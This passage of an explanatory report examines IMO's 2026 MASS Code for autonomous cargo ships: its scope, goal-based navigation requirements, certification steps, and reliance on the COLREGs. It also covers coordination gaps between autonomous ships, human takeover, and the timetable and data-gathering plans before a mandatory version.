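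The COLREGs help by usually giving two ships roles before they exchange any messages, whereas two TCAS units start with no assigned directions. But they also complicate coordination, because a message that contradicted those roles would recreate the conflict at Überlingen, with one ship following the message and the other following the rules. Aviation resolved that conflict by giving the TCAS advisory priority over the controller for less than a minute. Ships take much longer to manoeuvre, and crewed ships that can't receive the messages will continue to follow the COLREGs, so at sea the rules should take priority.

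The greatest difference is how often the software changes. Aviation's logic does not learn in service, and new versions arrive slowly. Specialists proposed the improved reversal logic in 2004, the standard appeared in 2008, and Europe made it mandatory in 2015. This slow pace keeps a compatibility test useful for years, but it also leaves known faults in service. In the five years after Überlingen, European airspace had eight more incidents in which TCAS failed to reverse.

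Shipping could avoid much of this delay by standardizing only the messages and the tie-break rule, and letting manufacturers update the rest of their software after a compatibility test. A policy that keeps learning on board would not fit this arrangement, because it could gradually change when it gives way while still sending valid messages.

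## The international code for autonomous ships

IMO adopted the first international code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is not binding, and its final text is public. Its basic standard is that an autonomous ship should be as safe as a conventional one. Aviation regulators made compatibility with existing systems a condition for approving a new one, but the MASS Code has no such condition.

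### Which ships the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships that come under SOLAS and have systems for autonomous or remote operation, whether or not a crew is on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower limit as 500 gross tonnage, and MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) describes the ships as large and trading internationally. If software navigates while people run the engine room, the Code applies to the navigation.

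The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries or government ships on non-commercial service. It would therefore not have applied to the boats in the US Navy test off California or to NOAA's research craft on Lake Erie, which were also far too small. Most commercial survey USVs are too small as well. IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels "as far as practicable".

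Some of the best-known autonomous ships also appear to fall outside the Code. The Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto seems to be excluded because it carries passengers. The container ships Genbu and Mikage sail between two Japanese ports, and the relevant part of SOLAS generally covers only international voyages. Japan could still choose to apply the Code to these ships.

The Code applies only when the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. A flag state might decide that existing rules are enough for a crewed merchant ship with HiNAS Control, even though that software can manoeuvre around other vessels by itself.

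### Goals instead of fixed rules

A prescriptive rule specifies what a ship must do, such as giving way at least 12 minutes before the closest point of approach. A goal-based rule specifies a result and lets the maker choose how to achieve it. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), the first two parts of the Code are prescriptive and the third is goal-based. The prescriptive parts deal mostly with certificates, documents and procedures. The navigation rules are in the third part, so they are goal-based.

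Each chapter in that part has a goal, functional requirements that serve it, and usually "expected performances" that show what meeting a requirement involves. For collision avoidance, they are roughly as follows:

- **Goal:** safe navigation.
- **Functional requirement:** the navigation system has a means of acting in accordance with the COLREGs to prevent collisions and groundings.
- **Expected performances:** decisions to change course or speed are timely and within safe operating limits; each action is based on an assessment of the risk; and avoiding one danger does not create an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment.

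None of these contains a number. "Timely" is as open to interpretation as "early" is in the COLREGs, and the Code defines an intolerable risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

### How a ship gets its certificate

Approval starts with a concept of operations, a document that describes what the ship will do, where it will sail, which tasks software will perform and who will supervise them. It also sets the operational envelope, the conditions in which the ship can operate safely. The Code's template gives traffic density as a possible limit, for example a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles.

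If an owner sets that limit at eight ships and a ninth appears, the owner's ship has left its envelope and must enter a fallback state, a condition planned in advance, such as sailing slowly under a remote operator's control. But if it is the stand-on vessel in a crossing, slowing down could disrupt the other ship's manoeuvre just when traffic is heavy. The Code requires the fallback response to avoid harm to other ships, but the only people it requires the ship to notify that it has entered a fallback state are its own crew and remote operators.

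The next step is a risk assessment, which identifies hazards and the measures that will remove or reduce them. The Code requires it to address risks to people on board, the environment and the ship itself, but doesn't list risks to other ships. The assessment should still cover collisions involving the autonomous ship, since these would endanger that ship too, but it could overlook a manoeuvre that leaves two other ships in danger of hitting each other. The navigation chapter partly fills this gap by mentioning risks to other ships.

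The applicant then submits a test plan, which the flag state must approve. The plan must account for high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states. Testing includes detailed simulation, but simulation must not replace full-scale trials. This requirement is sensible for checking sensors and steering, but less helpful for close encounters between two autonomous ships, which are often too dangerous to stage at sea. The Code doesn't specify which encounters to simulate or whether the target ships should react.

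A provisional certificate can let the ship operate in a limited area for a limited time while trials continue. After the final review and a survey, the flag state or an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society, issues a MASS Safety Certificate. A remote operations centre, where people on shore can monitor or control the ship, needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates.

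The ship then has regular surveys, and an additional one after any major change to its autonomous systems. Such a change can include a software update that may affect "compatibility, security and stability". Any software change also requires a review of the concept of operations, and if the concept changes, the affected part of the risk assessment must be repeated. Like the classification societies' rules, this process doesn't require a maker to tell other makers when a change causes its ships to give way later.

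### Provisions for ships that meet

Five chapters are especially relevant to encounters. None of them specifically addresses behaviour towards other autonomous ships, common messages between ships, learned software or tests against other makers' systems. The closest provisions are these:

| Chapter | Closest provision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of navigation | Avoiding one danger must not create an intolerable risk to other ships | How to predict or test the other ships' responses |
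| Software principles | Software must be explainable, consistent and tested throughout its life | How a learned policy can show this |
| Connectivity | The ship and its operations centre need a reliable, authenticated link | A link to other ships |
| Remote operations | The centre must be able to communicate with third parties and be compatible with its ships | A common message format and compatibility with other makers' ships |
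| Alert management | Alerts must tell crew and operators about fallback states and serious failures | A warning to nearby ships |

Two short provisions elsewhere in the Code could support stronger requirements. One of the Code's objectives is for all ships to "safely coexist without impeding or negatively impacting each other". A flag state could reasonably cite this when asking a maker to test its software against a competitor's. Another provision calls for interoperability with "systems, devices, applications, and technologies". This is more naturally read as covering equipment that has to work together on one ship and at its operations centre, but it could include systems on other ships.

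The Code never mentions machine learning, which fits its principle of technological neutrality. Some of its software principles suit learned systems well, such as those calling for auditable data sources and software that avoids unintended bias. But under the Code, systems should also adapt to changing environments, and software should perform consistently. A maker could cite the principle on adaptation in favour of learning on board, and a flag state could cite the one on consistency against it. The requirement for a survey after a major change doesn't resolve this disagreement, because a policy that changes a little every day may never have an obvious major change.

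The connectivity chapter deals only with the link between a ship and its operations centre. A ship could meet every requirement in it and still have no way to announce a turn to another ship. Ships may choose whether to carry the newer VDES radio, which could transmit such an announcement. The template for the concept of operations lists communication with other ships among the possible limits on where a ship can operate, but the applicant decides what that communication will contain.

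The remote operations chapter allows only one location to control a ship at a time, and the ship and the operations centre must both clearly show which one. Nearby ships don't receive this information, so their software can't determine whether a program or a person is controlling the ship. In one of the Code's examples, a centre adds a second autonomous ship, which may require a review of the original approval. That review could consider what happens if the two ships meet, but the example is about whether the centre can manage both.

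### Reliance on the COLREGs

The Code requires autonomous ships to follow the COLREGs and gives them no privileges over conventional ships. This avoids a second set of traffic rules that crewed ships might not know. It also brings the gaps in the COLREGs into the approval process.

Ships A and B from the first worked example could probably both get certificates, because each maker could argue that its setting, 6 minutes for A and 12 for B, was "timely". Only a test in which the target ship slowed down, as B does, would show A passing within about 260 metres of it. A would then presumably fail the Code's standard on intolerable risk, but the Code does not require such a test.

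The flag state chooses the test. It agrees on the evaluation criteria with the applicant, decides how much evidence it needs, and may accept a different approval process or waive chapters in the third part. If one flag state tested with a 5-degree boundary for head-on meetings and another with 10 degrees, the systems on two ships with valid certificates could still assign conflicting roles in the same meeting.

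Classification societies could reduce such differences by using the same tests, since they do much of this work for flag states. Their association, IACS, contributed technical proposals to the final draft of the Code. Coastal states also have some influence, because IMO's resolution adopting the Code leaves room for governments to take additional safety measures within their jurisdictions. A country with a busy strait might, for example, ask for evidence that the autonomous ships using it can operate safely around each other.

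### Human control during an encounter

Every ship under the Code must have a human master, on board or at an operations centre, who can intervene. Crew and remote operators responsible for autonomous functions must always be ready to take them over. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the legal scholar Friedman (2026) argues that this seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. Friedman worked from the last draft, but the adopted text keeps these provisions.

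The contradiction seems milder than Friedman suggests. Under the Code, a process is autonomous if it can determine actions without human intervention under specified conditions, and a person can supervise such a process without making its decisions. The practical difficulty is that the Code requires operators to have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control, but doesn't set a minimum. If A's software alerted its operator only when it was about to turn, the operator would have 6 minutes to understand the encounter and act, and the ship may take minutes to respond.

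A takeover can also make the other ship's predictions wrong. B's software may have begun to predict A's automatic behaviour correctly when a person at A's operations centre chooses a different manoeuvre. Human oversight is still a valuable safeguard, especially while the software is new, but tests should include encounters in which an operator takes over halfway through.

### The timetable

IMO plans to develop a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, together with a new SOLAS chapter to give it legal force. It expects to adopt that version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

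Earlier dates come partly from older plans. Cain and Orford (2022), in *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, reported plans to finish the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring the mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. MarineLink correctly reports that the Code will be voluntary for "at least two years", but readers could take this to mean that binding rules will arrive in 2028.

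Even 2032 may be too early. At the May session, several delegations called the schedule unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group on the Code acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 target for adoption, which it may revisit. DNV describes 2032 as the earliest possible date.

### What IMO will learn from the voluntary period

IMO calls the voluntary period an experience-building phase. The U.S. Coast Guard expects governments to submit data on how the Code works so that IMO can see what to change. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it.

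As of early December 2026, the Maritime Safety Committee had not decided whether to collect or share data on encounters between autonomous ships. Its next session was scheduled for 14 to 18 December, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

The draft instructions for that session are promising but general. The working group would design a reporting template, choose the data fields and formats, and specify a central data repository. DNV adds that the phase will cover stakeholders' access to data, although it is unclear whether competing makers will be included.

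Governments and industry had already submitted proposals for the May session. Japan suggested a standard feedback form and three categories of feedback. South Korea proposed three stages, based on IMO's experience with its ballast water convention. One Sea, an industry association for autonomous shipping, asked for standardised data, strict deadlines and a search for barriers to new technology. IMO's summaries of these proposals don't mention encounters between autonomous ships.

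The Code already requires ships to keep much of the necessary data. Ships must store logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. Flag states and accident investigators have the right to request these logs, but other makers do not. After a close pass that causes no damage, the 30 days may end before anyone asks for the logs.

Under a good reporting template, any close encounter between two autonomous ships would therefore be reported soon afterwards. The report should include each ship's software version, the role each assigned itself, when each first manoeuvred and how far apart they passed. Without both ships' records, an analyst might see an unnecessary turn by one ship and miss the other ship's change of speed that caused it.

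Encounters between two autonomous ships will be rare at first. If one ship in 100 is autonomous and ships meet at random, only one encounter in 10,000 will be of this kind. Data from service may therefore reveal few problems before 2030, so makers will also need to test their systems together in simulation. DNV notes that the experience-building phase does not have to be complete before IMO adopts the mandatory Code.

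### Flexible goals or fixed behaviour

IMO designed the Code to avoid unintended barriers to new technology, and delegations in May defended this aim because the technology and experience with it are still developing. One Sea's interest in identifying barriers is consistent with this aim, as is Porathe's defence of open wording in the COLREGs.

There are good reasons for this flexibility. Few large autonomous ships are in service, so any number chosen now would rest mainly on simulations and the habits of human crews. A fixed time for starting a turn might also suit a nimble ship but be far too late for a tanker. If IMO put a bad number into a binding treaty, correcting it could take years.

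Support for more specific requirements comes mostly from outside the May debate. IMO's report of the session records no proposal for fixed manoeuvring rules. The European Commission wants further standards for AI in navigation equipment, and the NTSB wants American standards for collision avoidance. The most concrete proposal is Bonser's Australian test, which includes minimum passing distances and times to act.

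The best argument for fixed requirements is that a goal for each ship can't by itself solve a coordination problem. More freedom in how to meet the goal gives makers more ways to differ. Waiting could also make a common standard harder to introduce, because by 2032 makers may have spent more than five years training their software around the behavior of each other's ships.

IMO could keep the Code's goals for most of a ship's design and add an expected performance on compatibility, requiring each system to handle a set of reactive target ships. The times and distances could vary by class of ship and go into a separate test standard, since that would be easier to revise than a treaty. Flag states could try provisional values during the voluntary period, when they can still drop a bad one without amending SOLAS.
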